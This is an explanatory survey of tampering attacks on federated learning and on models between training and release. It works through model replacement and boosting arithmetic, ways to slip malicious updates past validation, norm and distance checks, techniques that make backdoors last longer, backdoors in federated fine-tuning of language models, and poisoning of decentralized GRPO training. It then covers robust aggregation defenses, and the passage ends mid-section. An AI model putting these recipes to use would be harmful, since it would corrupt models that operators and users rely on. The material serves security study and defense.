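# Model Tampering in Federated Learning and Between Training and Deployment

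## How models are trained, released and tampered with

A machine learning model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations that combines them with an input to produce an output. To set the parameters, a training program compares the model's outputs with the right answers for a batch of examples, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Even a small network for reading handwritten digits can have more than 1.6 million parameters. Anyone who can change the parameters can change what the model does without leaving a suspicious line of code for a reviewer to find.

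Model tampering means changing a model's parameters, or the process that sets them, against the owner's wishes. It can happen during federated learning, where many outside parties contribute to the parameters by design. It can also happen between training and deployment, when the finished model's parameters are a file that people copy, convert and load.

### A round of federated averaging

Federated learning trains one shared model, called the global model, across many participants, called clients, who keep their data to themselves. A central server coordinates the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it with phones in mind. A model that predicts the next word learns best from what people really type, but that text includes passwords and private messages.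 *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank as production uses.

Training proceeds in rounds. The server selects some of the clients and sends them the current parameters, *w<sub>t</sub>*. Each selected client *k* trains the model on its own data for a few passes and ends up with slightly different parameters. It subtracts the parameters it received from the ones it now has, and sends the difference, its update Δ<sub>k</sub>, to the server. The server takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to the old parameters:

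$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

*S<sub>t</sub>* is the set of clients selected in round *t*, *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of training examples that client *k* holds, and *n* is the total over the selected clients. The weights add to one, so averaging the updates gives the same result as averaging the clients' whole models, which is how McMahan and colleagues first described the method. Some systems also multiply the average by a server learning rate to make each round's step larger or smaller.

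Suppose three hospitals hold 100, 300 and 600 records, and one model parameter is 0.50. After local training, their updates to it are +0.10, +0.04 and −0.05. The average, weighted by number of records, is 0.010 + 0.012 − 0.030 = −0.008, so the new value is 0.492. The smallest hospital sent the largest update, but the weighting cut it to a tenth of its size. This dilution is the main obstacle for a dishonest client.

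The server combines updates using an aggregation rule, most commonly the weighted average, which includes each Δ<sub>k</sub> without checking it. The server does not see a client's data or training. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates, it does not see individual updates either.

### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides federations into two types, cross-device and cross-silo. The difference matters for almost every claim about attacks. A cross-device federation draws on a million to ten billion phones or similar devices, selects between 50 and 5,000 of them per round, and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. At least 5% of the selected devices are expected to drop out, and the server keeps no lasting identity for any device. A cross-silo federation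 joins between two and a hundred organizations, such as banks or hospitals. The server can identify each organization, and most or all take part in every round.

In both settings the clients' data are usually non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs from one client to the next. IID (independent and identically distributed) data would look like random draws from one common pool. McMahan and colleagues measured how non-IID data affect training speed by spreading a standard set of handwritten digits over 100 clients. With shuffled digits, the global model reached 99% accuracy after 34 rounds. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, it needed 350 rounds with the same training settings. Non-IID data do not always slow training, however. For a model trained on Shakespeare's lines, with each speaking role as a client, the natural uneven split took 41 rounds to reach the target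 accuracy and an evenly shuffled split took 192, perhaps because a few roles had a great deal of text.

For security, how much clients' updates differ matters more than how fast the model trains. A children's hospital and a cancer clinic will send quite different updates even when both are honest, so a server cannot simply treat an unusual update as malicious. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) uses IID data for all clients in its attack experiments because honest updates then resemble one another, which makes a malicious one harder to hide. Honest updates vary more in real federations, so a malicious one is easier to hide there.

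### From the last round to a running service

The global model from the last training round still has to be selected and tested before release. In the workflow that Avent and colleagues describe, engineers train several variants, compare them on test data or held-out clients, and choose one. The chosen model then goes through manual quality checks, a live comparison with its predecessor on some users' devices, and a staged rollout, so that the operator can withdraw a bad model before it reaches everyone. The versions that clients receive during training are never used to make predictions for users.

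A model can pass through the stages below between training and use, whether or not it was trained with federated learning. The order varies, and many models skip or repeat stages.

| Stage | What happens to the parameters | Who can write to them |
|---|---|---|
| Federated rounds | The server adds averaged updates to the global model | Clients, through their updates; the server's operator, directly |
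| Checkpoint | The training program saves a copy to disk | Engineers, training jobs, and anyone else with write access to that disk |
| Fine-tuning | Further training on narrower data changes the parameters or adds an adapter, a small set of extra ones | The team or contractor doing the work; indirectly, whoever supplies its data |
| Conversion | A tool rewrites the file in another format, often with fewer bits per parameter (quantization) | Whoever runs the tool, and whoever maintains its code |
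| Storage | The file sits in a company registry or on a public hub | Accounts with upload rights; the host's administrators |
| Distribution | Copies travel to data centers, customers or phones | Operators of mirrors and update servers; resellers |
| Serving | A program loads the parameters into memory and answers requests | That program, the machine's administrators, and an intruder with equivalent access |

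The federated rounds are the only stage at which strangers routinely have a form of write access to the model. At every later stage, an attacker has to be an insider or a supplier, steal someone's credentials, or exploit a flaw in software or hardware. Access at these stages is harder to get but more valuable to the attacker, because nobody averages the attacker's changes with those of honest parties.

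A quality check covers only the model's parameters at the time of the check. If a contractor converts the file afterwards, or an intruder swaps it on the update server, users run a model that nobody tested.

### Comiter's three routes and the two meanings of "model poisoning"

An early policy report on the subject sorts these openings by what the attacker corrupts. Comiter (2019), in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, uses "poisoning" for any attack that leaves the model itself flawed, as opposed to attacks that feed a sound model a deceptive input. He distinguishes three routes:

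- **Dataset poisoning** puts false or mislabeled examples into the training data and leaves the training procedure alone. If some pictures of Bob carry the label "Alice", a face-recognition lock may admit Bob.
- **Algorithm poisoning** exploits weaknesses in the learning procedure. Comiter's one developed case is federated learning, where an attacker controls both the data and the training program on their own device.
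- **Model poisoning** replaces or alters the finished product. A trained model is "just a file living within a computer", as Comiter puts it, and an intruder can edit it or substitute another at various points in the distribution pipeline, however clean its training was.

The scheme is useful because each route needs a different defender, namely whoever curates the data, runs the aggregation or guards the files. Researchers did not widely adopt its vocabulary, and in the technical literature "model poisoning" most often means what Comiter calls algorithm poisoning. Bhagoji and colleagues define it as poisoning the updates that a client sends to the server, as opposed to poisoning data. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) and *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defenses, also use the term for attacks in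 which clients manipulate their training or its results. Comiter himself uses the term this way once, when he writes in his passage on algorithm poisoning that federated learning is vulnerable to "model poisoning attacks".

Bodies that write guidance for industry have moved towards a wider sense of "model poisoning". The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term when an adversary controls the model and its parameters, and gives federated learning and tampering by suppliers as the two main settings. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, separates poisoning in the development environment from poisoning in the supply chain, and its *Runtime conventional security threats* adds a version in which the attacker alters parameters inside the live system. The EU AI Act applies the term to pre-trained components used in training.

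In a headline or a contract, "model poisoning" could therefore mean either that a malicious phone sent bad updates or that someone swapped a model file. From here on, the term means direct manipulation of either parameters or updates, and the text specifies which. "Data poisoning" means attacks that corrupt only the training data, and "algorithm poisoning" appears only as Comiter's term.

Some attacks involve both data poisoning and model tampering. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns of attackers who take an existing model, fine-tune it on poisoned data and pass it on. For a company that downloads the model, it is more useful to treat this as model tampering, since the company has no training data to inspect.

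The distinction between data poisoning and model poisoning is sharper in federated learning. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(*x*, *y*), which returns the larger of two numbers and whose gradient with respect to either is always 0 or 1. A client that trains honestly on corrupted data can report only one of those values, while a client that writes its update by hand can report a million. Model poisoning can therefore produce updates that no dataset could, but the attacker must first break into the training software on the device. Data poisoning requires only control of what the device records.

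### What attackers want

An untargeted attack makes the model worse in general. In the extreme case, the attacker controls Byzantine clients, a term from distributed computing for participants that may send anything, through malice or malfunction. Byzantine clients can stop training from converging, but a modest attack may serve a competitor better. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that if an attack holds a model at 80% accuracy when it could have reached 85%, the operator may never find out, because no benchmark shows that 85% was possible.

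A backdoor leaves a model's ordinary performance intact and adds a hidden behavior that appears only on inputs with a chosen feature, the trigger. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark is present. The trigger can also be a natural property of the input, which makes the attack a semantic backdoor. For example, if the model labels every green car as a bird, nobody has to alter the picture. Researchers report accuracy on clean inputs, which should stay high if the attack is to escape notice, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the output the attacker wants.

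"Targeted attack" is a looser term. Many authors use it for backdoors, and also for attacks on a few specific inputs with no trigger. Bhagoji and colleagues made a global model classify one picture of a sandal as a sneaker while it still performed well on everything else. Comiter cites that work as an example of attacks that generally degrade a model, which is the opposite of its stated aim. Avent and colleagues note that targeted and untargeted goals can overlap, since a backdoor whose trigger occurs in nearly every input amounts to an untargeted attack.

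### What attackers can do

Published results are hard to compare without knowing what each experiment assumed about the attacker, starting with the attacker's position in the system. A malicious client, or someone who intercepts and rewrites a client's traffic, influences the model through the average. An attacker who controls the server is not constrained by the average and can easily cause either kind of damage. Most of the federated learning literature assumes an honest server and studies attacks by clients.

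The influence an attacker gains from controlling a given number of clients depends on the size of the federation. One phone among a hundred million has a negligible effect in most rounds, while one hospital among ten supplies about a tenth of every average. An attacker who controls several clients can also coordinate them within a round, or pass what they learn to clients that the server selects later.

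Attacks by malicious clients differ in how much the attacker must know. Sending random noise requires no knowledge. An attack that reverses the average of the honest updates requires those updates or a good estimate of them, and Zhang and colleagues list several published attacks that assume the attacker can see them. Other attacks assume the attacker knows the aggregation rule. Researchers disagree about whether the attacker knows the current global model. Avent and colleagues consider it normal for the attacker to have this model, since the server broadcasts it to its clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that in a phone federation only the few selected devices receive the latest version, and that a phone uses a different model for its own predictions, so an attacker must break into many devices to keep up. This objection does not apply to a cross-silo federation, where every member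 receives every version. Li and colleagues take a middle position and assume the attacker has a copy that may be outdated.

The number of chances an attacker gets also depends on the number of clients. If 1,000 of 100 million phones are selected in each of 1,000 rounds, a given phone has about a 1% chance of taking part even once. A bank in a consortium of ten would take part in all 1,000 rounds and could adjust its attack after each one. This difference matters most for backdoors because, as NIST notes, most backdoors planted through updates fade unless the compromised clients keep participating.

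An intruder who tampers with a stored model faces none of these limits. The file contains every parameter, so the intruder doesn't have to estimate any of them and can test a modified copy in private as often as necessary before swapping it in. One successful write is enough if nobody downstream compares the file with the original.

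## Planting a backdoor through one client's update

Averaging divides a dishonest client's update by roughly the number of clients in the round. A client that knows the divisor can cancel the division by multiplying its update by the same number before sending it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack based on this, called model replacement. The attacker trains a complete model that does the ordinary job well and also contains the backdoor, then sends the update that will make the average match that model.

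### The arithmetic of model replacement

Suppose the server selects *m* clients, gives them equal weight and multiplies the average of their updates by a server learning rate η. If client *a* is the attacker, the round produces

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{m}\Big(\Delta_a + \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k\Big)$$

The attacker wants the left side to equal *X*, the backdoored model. Solving for the attacker's update gives

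$$\Delta_a = \frac{m}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq a} \Delta_k$$

The attacker cannot see the last term, which is the sum of the honest updates, but once the global model has nearly converged, those updates mostly reflect quirks of individual clients' data and largely cancel out. The attacker therefore drops the term and sends (*m*/η)(*X* − *w<sub>t</sub>*). Bagdasaryan and colleagues write the factor as *n*/η, where *n* is the total number of participants in the federation, because in their formula the server divides by *n* rather than the smaller *m*. Either way, the factor is the inverse of the fraction of a client's update that the server adds to the model.

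For example, an attacker wants to move a single parameter from its global value of 0.50 to 0.80. There are ten clients, η is 1, and the nine honest clients each send +0.02, or +0.18 in total.

| What the attacker sends | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|
| +0.30, unscaled | 0.50 + (0.30 + 0.18)/10 | 0.548 |
| +3.00, scaled tenfold | 0.50 + (3.00 + 0.18)/10 | 0.818 |
| +0.30, with a false data count | 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02 | 0.660 |
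| +0.60, with a false data count | 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02 | 0.810 |

The scaled update overshoots by 0.018, exactly the amount the honest clients contributed. In a real model, the attacker applies the same factor to millions of parameters.

In the last two rows, the server weights each update by the amount of data the client reports, without checking it. Every client has 100 records, but the attacker claims 900. This brings the claimed total to 1,800 and raises the attacker's weight from a tenth to a half. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) gives the scaling factor under such weighting as the total data count divided by the attacker's own count. The false claim reduces that factor from ten to two, so the attacker can send a much smaller update, which is less likely to stand out.

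Zhang and colleagues point out in their benchmark that clients usually know neither the number of participants nor the server learning rate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest estimating the scaling factor by raising it each round and checking how well the returned model performs the backdoor task. A rough estimate is enough. In their word-prediction test, the exact factor was 100, but smaller factors also produced high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones did not break the model's ordinary performance.

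### One scaled update against many poisoned datasets

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried the attack on two tasks. For image classification, they spread CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, unevenly over 100 clients and selected ten clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall. The dataset holds 12 to 30 pictures of each kind. The researchers gave the attacker all but three, which they kept for testing. The attacker mixed 20 backdoor pictures into each batch of 64 so that the model also learned to label other cars correctly. The attacker trained for longer than honest clients, but at a lower learning rate to stay close to the global model.

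In the word-prediction experiment, 83,293 Reddit users served as clients, and 100 were selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to finish a chosen phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". This is a semantic backdoor, which an ordinary user can trigger by typing the phrase.

A single scaled update in one round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% on both tasks without reducing accuracy on the main task. An attacker who only poisoned the training data, without scaling the update, failed to plant the backdoor in one round.

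The gap remained when attackers could take part repeatedly. On images, an attacker controlling 1% of the clients matched a data poisoner controlling 20%. On text, 0.01% of the clients, or about eight of 80,000, were enough for a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many clients to reach the same accuracy, though the paper's figures differ, with 400 clients in the introduction and 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, in the results.

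A single update could also carry ten word-prediction backdoors at once. Each reached at least 90% accuracy, and main-task accuracy fell by less than one percent. The update had to be larger to carry all ten, and a backdoor's wording also affects the size. Planting "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" took an update with a norm (overall length) of 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" lowered the norm to 26.7, while the unusual ending "palatable" raised it to 89.5. If the server uses norm clipping, which shrinks any update above a set length, an attacker therefore does best with a rare trigger and a common ending.

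### Boosting and alternating minimization

Bhagoji and colleagues assumed a more limited attacker, which controlled one client, colluded with nobody and could not see the other clients' current updates. It tried to make the model misclassify one image, the sandal picture mentioned earlier, as a sneaker. In the main experiments, all ten clients took part in every round.

The basic method, boosting, resembles model replacement. The client trains its model to predict the wrong label, then multiplies the resulting update by ten, the inverse of the client's weight in the average. After three rounds, the global model predicted the wrong label with high confidence.

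A server that looked at individual updates could have caught this. Bhagoji and colleagues imagined two checks. The server could add one client's update alone to the global model and measure accuracy on validation data, or it could compare the distances between updates. A model with only the boosted update added never came within 10% of the global model's accuracy. The attacker's next step was therefore to minimize a sum of three terms:

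$$\lambda\,L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{own data}} + \rho\,\lVert \Delta_a - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{previous}} \rVert$$

The first term is the error on the sandal, multiplied by the boosting factor λ. The second is the ordinary training error on the client's own data, which keeps validation accuracy up. The third, weighted by ρ, penalizes distance from the honest clients' average update in the previous round. A client that took part in that round can recover this average by comparing successive global models and subtracting its own contribution. Updates trained on the combined objective passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

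Alternating minimization does better by separating the goals. In each pass over its data, the client first takes a step towards the wrong label and boosts that step. It then takes ten steps that reduce only the other two terms, which repairs the damage to accuracy and pulls the update back towards the honest clients' updates. The global model mislabeled the sandal with high confidence within a few rounds, and the distances between the attacker's update and the others overlapped with the distances among honest updates. When the attacker also used the previous round to predict what the others would send, confidence in the wrong label in the second round was 0.47, compared with 0.17 without the prediction.

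Bhagoji and colleagues objected that scaling the whole update is ineffective before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that a backdoor planted by boosting fades quickly, so the attacker must return in every round, and that boosting fails to converge on large networks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' own results partly support the objection to scaling, since backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon disappeared. Honest updates in those rounds are large and point in a common direction, so they do not cancel. An attacker whose phone is selected once, late in training, needs model replacement, while a member of a small consortium can boost a little in every round.

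### Why mislabeled data did so much less

Bhagoji and colleagues also tested whether mislabeled data alone would work. They added up to 1,000 copies of the sandal, labeled as a sneaker, to the malicious client's training set. In some runs, they added slight noise so that the copies differed. The attack had no effect on the global model's answer. In ordinary centralized training, around 50 poisoned examples can be enough for such an attack to work.

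The client's own model may well learn the wrong label, but the server then divides the client's update by ten. In the table's first row, this shrinks a desired change of 0.30 to 0.03. The other nine clients are training on correctly labeled sandals and sneakers, so their updates push the shared model toward the correct labels.

Multiplying the poisoned update by ten does not make the attack work, because it amplifies everything the client learned from its data along with the backdoor. Averaging would normally dilute the quirks of one client's ordinary learning, but after boosting they reach the global model at full strength and reduce its general performance. Direct manipulation lets the attacker amplify only the malicious part of the update.

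The sandal was a poor target for data poisoning because every honest client had plenty of evidence against the false label. This result therefore does not show that data poisoning always fails in federated learning.

### Rare inputs and divided triggers

Wang and colleagues chose inputs that rarely appear in honest clients' data. They call these edge-case inputs, meaning inputs with a low but nonzero probability under the data distribution. On CIFAR-10, their attacker labeled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The dataset contains airplanes but none in Southwest's colors, so honest training seldom corrects the error. In a handwriting task, the attacker labeled sevens from old Swedish church records as ones.

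With edge-case inputs, even a client that trained honestly on poisoned data could plant a backdoor under plain averaging. The attack was weak if the client's dataset contained too few edge-case examples or consisted only of them. Across the image and text tasks, attackers needed to control about 0.5% to 1% of clients. When honest clients held half of the edge-case examples with correct labels, the attack weakened but still worked fairly well.

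An attacker who controls the training program can train a backdoor on rare inputs while keeping the update small enough to get past norm clipping. To do this, the program repeatedly pulls the model back to within a fixed distance of the global model during local training. Wang and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions on the network, if small changes to a model's inputs can cause an error, small changes to its weights can produce a backdoor that causes the same error. Few users ever submit the rare inputs, which limits the backdoor's reach, but those who do may all belong to one group, such as people in a particular traditional dress.

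The distributed backdoor attack in *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) divides a trigger pattern among several malicious clients, so that each trains on one fragment. No client trains on the whole pattern, but the global model responds to it more strongly than to any fragment. Each client's update looks less suspicious than in earlier attacks, and the backdoor fades more slowly. On handwritten digits, the divided trigger still had an 89% attack success rate after 50 rounds, against 21% when one client had planted the whole pattern. The comparison kept the number of altered pixels equal, but the distributed attackers sent four scaled updates and the single attacker sent one, which may account for part of the gap. The attack also requires control of several clients.

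### Neurotoxin and the lifespan of a backdoor

A backdoor fades because honest clients keep training. If it depends on one parameter that the attacker has raised, any later update that lowers this parameter may erase it, so its chance of surviving falls with every round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw signs of this in their word-prediction model. About 94% of the model's parameters encode individual words, and clients change only those for words in their own text, so a backdoor with a rare trigger sentence stayed largely undisturbed.

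*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to every parameter. In a typical round, a small share of the parameters accounts for most of the change to the model. The attacker finds the parameters that changed most in the last global update, roughly the top 1%, and trains the backdoor without changing them. This adds one line of code to an existing attack. If the attacker excludes too many parameters, the backdoor is hard to train into the rest.

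Lifespan here is the number of rounds after the attacker's last update during which backdoor accuracy stays above 50%. The results below come from a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, with norm clipping on throughout and one malicious client in each round of the attack.

| Trigger and federation | Rounds attacked | Lifespan, ordinary backdoor | Lifespan, Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words, 10 clients per round | 40 | 17 | 70 |
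| Three words, 10 clients per round | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| Two words, 10 clients per round | 80 | 54 | 93 |
| One word, 10 clients per round | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| Three words, 100 clients per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |

Neurotoxin helped most with the single common word, which honest clients' text would otherwise overwrite soonest. In the last row, only 150 of 300,000 updates were malicious. Random noise the server added to the model cut the 70 rounds in the first row to 41, a proportionally larger drop than the ordinary backdoor's, from 17 to 13. Honest clients' updates barely change the parameters that Neurotoxin uses, so noise disturbs them more.

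Even these improved lifespans are short next to the 500 to 10,000 rounds of a typical phone federation, so a backdoor planted halfway through training will probably be gone by release. The attacker has to plant it near the end, keep replanting it, or hope that the operator releases a version while it is still present. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that backdoors planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last much longer than earlier ones. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement, which is carried out near convergence, as highly effective but less realistic.

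### Federated fine-tuning of language models

When several organizations fine-tune a large language model together, each client usually trains an adapter and sends only the changes to it. In the *FedGraph* experiments (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the adapter had 16.8 million parameters, while the LLaMA 2 model had about 6.7 billion. The server averages these updates as it would for a small image model, so the arithmetic of scaling an update still applies.

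Chen and colleagues used ten clients, up to four of them malicious, and all ten took part in each of 20 rounds. The malicious clients trained on poisoned examples starting in the first round and multiplied their updates by 1.2. Such a small factor is enough because four of ten clients already have a combined weight of 0.4 in an equal-weight average, and scaling raises it to 0.48. A single malicious client would need a factor of ten to replace the model.

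The table gives attack success rates under plain averaging. Each cell has two ranges across five ways of building the trigger, the first for inputs with the trigger and the second for inputs without it.

| Attacker's goal | LLaMA 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative answers | 44–92%; 0–3% | 18–52%; 1–15% | 7–38%; 0% |
| Refusal of ordinary requests | 40–91%; 0–1% | 36–85%; 0–1% | 21–41%; 0–4% |
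| Wrong sentiment label | 67–74%; 37–51% | 62–76%; 29–51% | 51–69%; 20–54% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 43–57%; 40–47% | 28–38%; 28–32% | 38–46%; 45–64% |

The first two goals produced real backdoors, although success varied a good deal between models. In the last row, however, the models complied with harmful requests about as often without the trigger as with it, and Mistral did so more often without it. The attack caused this, since LLaMA complied with at most 1% of untriggered harmful requests when a defense filtered out suspicious clients. The poisoned examples seem to have weakened the models' refusals in general. An operator who tests for harmful answers would notice that without knowing the trigger.

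Older data-poisoning backdoors therefore also work against federated adapters, at least when the attacker controls a large minority of the clients in a small federation. The experiment does not show whether a single client could plant such a backdoor, or whether Neurotoxin works on adapters, which have far fewer parameters in which to hide one.

### Decentralized reinforcement learning

In some newer training schemes the participants exchange no parameters at all. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for language models. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a fixed rule scores them, for instance by checking the final number in a math problem. Each answer's advantage is its score *r<sub>i</sub>* relative to the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

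$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and other answers less likely. In the decentralized version of this training, many computers generate answers and send them to one another as text, and each computer updates its own copy of the model. The closest thing to a client's update is a batch of these answers.

Scaling up a parameter update doesn't work here because the participants don't average parameters. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes a different attack. Every token of an answer receives the same advantage, and the reward rule typically checks only the format and the final result, so an attacker can write a correct solution, add unwanted text to the reasoning, and still get the full score. The honest participants' models then learn the added text along with the mathematics.

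The attacker can still increase its influence by choosing its answers carefully. If it writes all twelve answers to a prompt and every one is correct, the scores are equal, so all the advantages are zero and the models learn nothing from them. If it makes six answers correct but poisoned and the other six gibberish, the mean and standard deviation of the scores are both one half, and each poisoned answer gets an advantage of +1. Blagoev and colleagues recommend this even split for an attacker who controls a whole group.

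The experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters and one malicious participant among four. Within about 40 training steps, almost all of the honest models' answers contained a planted phrase. An attack that taught the models that two plus two and two times two equal five succeeded about 90% of the time. Another got honest models to import an attacker's software library in more than half of their programming answers. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of answers, which makes a model more expensive to run. The planted phrase is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because it appears whatever the question. The false arithmetic is closer to one, because it appears only when a problem calls for that calculation.

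Two defenses stopped the planted phrase and the software library. In one, each participant checked whether its own model could plausibly have produced every token of an answer. In the other, a separate language model judged the answers. The token check missed the false sum, which a model may produce by chance. With the judge, the honest models learned the false sum and then unlearned it after about 50 steps. Neither defense stopped the overlong answers, because they were correct and came from the shared model itself.

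*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO on a single trusted system has no outside preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. Decentralized GRPO is vulnerable because it accepts answers from unknown participants, which lets an attacker influence training even though no participant can directly change another's parameters.

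## Aggregation rules that tolerate malicious updates

As model replacement shows, one sufficiently large update can move a plain average anywhere. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that this holds for any rule that sums updates with fixed weights. Changing the weights helps only if the server gives the attacker a weight of zero, which requires already knowing who the attacker is.

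Robust aggregation rules replace the average with a formula that limits how far a minority of updates can move the result. Below, *n* is the number of updates in a round, *f* is the number of malicious updates the rule is set to tolerate, and *d* is the number of parameters.

### Medians and trimmed means

Suppose six clients each send an update to one parameter. Five honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.2, which average 0.99, and a malicious client sends −10. The mean of all six is about −0.84, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. If the attacker sent −1,000 instead, the mean would be about −166.

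The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, or the midpoint of the two middle values. In the example it is 0.95, whether the attacker sends −10 or −1,000. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter *j*, drops the *f* smallest and *f* largest, and averages the rest:

$$\mathrm{TM}_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f}\Delta_{(i),j}$$

Here Δ<sub>(i),j</sub> is the *i*-th smallest value. With *f* = 1, the rule drops −10 and the honest 1.2, and returns 0.9375.

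The geometric median treats each update as a point in *d*-dimensional space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\mathrm{GM} = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert v-\Delta_i\rVert$$

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' updates. Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the mean instead. Because the distances aren't squared, each update pulls on the result equally hard however far away it is, so a client gains nothing by sending a larger update in the same direction. With only one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median. In higher dimensions it has no closed formula, so the server approximates it in repeated steps.

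### Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns one client's entire update. A simpler rule would choose the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two colluding clients can defeat it. One sends an enormous update that drags the mean far away, and the other sends an update at the displaced mean, which then has the smallest sum. Krum therefore scores each update only against its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbors, the set *N<sub>i</sub>*, and returns the update with the lowest score:

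$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2$$

In the example, Krum scores each update against its three nearest neighbors. For 1.0, these are 0.9, 1.15 and 1.2, which give a score of 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.04 = 0.0725. The next-lowest score is 0.0875, for 1.15, and the malicious update scores about 354. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

Krum keeps only one update, so it loses the noise reduction that averaging provides. Multi-Krum averages *m* updates instead. Blanchard and colleagues proposed choosing them by running Krum *m* times and removing the chosen update after each run, which multiplies the computation by *m*. They left open whether the server could safely compute the scores once and average the *m* updates with the lowest scores. Practitioners came to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, but the score-once version had no robustness proof until Bareilles, Bouaziz and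 colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. In the example, the score-once version with *m* = 5 averages exactly the five honest updates and returns 0.99.

Bulyan, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced in 2018, combines Krum with trimming. In a model with millions of parameters, an update can be close to the others overall but far off in one parameter, which Krum alone can miss. Bulyan first runs Krum repeatedly to select *n* − 2*f* updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the *n* − 4*f* selected values closest to their median. Bulyan requires more honest clients than Krum alone.

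| Rule | Result in the example | Condition on malicious clients | Server's work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.84 | None tolerated | *nd* |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.95 | *f* < *n*/2 | *nd* |
| Trimmed mean | 0.9375 | *f* < *n*/2 | *nd* log *n* |
| Geometric median | 0.95 | *f* < *n*/2 | *nd* + *d*/ε² for precision ε |
| Krum | 1.0 | 2*f* + 2 < *n* | *n*²*d* |
| Multi-Krum, scored once | 0.99 | *f* < *n*/2, *m* ≤ *n* − *f* | *n*²*d* |
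| Bulyan | Needs seven clients | 4*f* + 3 ≤ *n* | *n*²*d* |

With 100 clients, Krum tolerates up to 48 malicious ones and Bulyan up to 24. The work column omits constant factors. Work that grows with the square of the number of clients matters little for ten hospitals, but for 5,000 phones Krum must compute about 12.5 million distances between vectors of *d* parameters every round.

*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that these limits apply to the clients in each round. Malicious clients can be a small share of the whole population but a larger share of some rounds. Suppose 10% of all clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round. Krum can tolerate three malicious clients among ten, but the server will draw four or more in about 1.3% of rounds.

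### Norm clipping, centered clipping and momentum

Norm clipping keeps the average but shortens any update longer than a limit τ:

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\Big)$$

In the earlier model replacement example, a scaled update of +3.0 raised a parameter from 0.50 to 0.818. With a clipping limit of 0.1, the server cuts that update to +0.1 and leaves the nine honest updates of +0.02 alone, so the new value is 0.50 + (0.10 + 0.18)/10 = 0.528. Clipping takes little computation, and the server doesn't need to guess the number of attackers. However, the attacker still moves the parameter by 0.01 each round, and could achieve the intended change of 0.30 by taking part in 30 rounds if honest updates didn't counteract it. In a real model, the limit applies to the length of the whole update, so the attacker can also concentrate the permitted change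 in a few parameters.

Centered clipping measures each update's length from an estimate *v* of the honest average, rather than from zero:

$$\mathrm{CC}=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\Delta_i-v)\cdot\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert\Delta_i-v\rVert}\Big)$$

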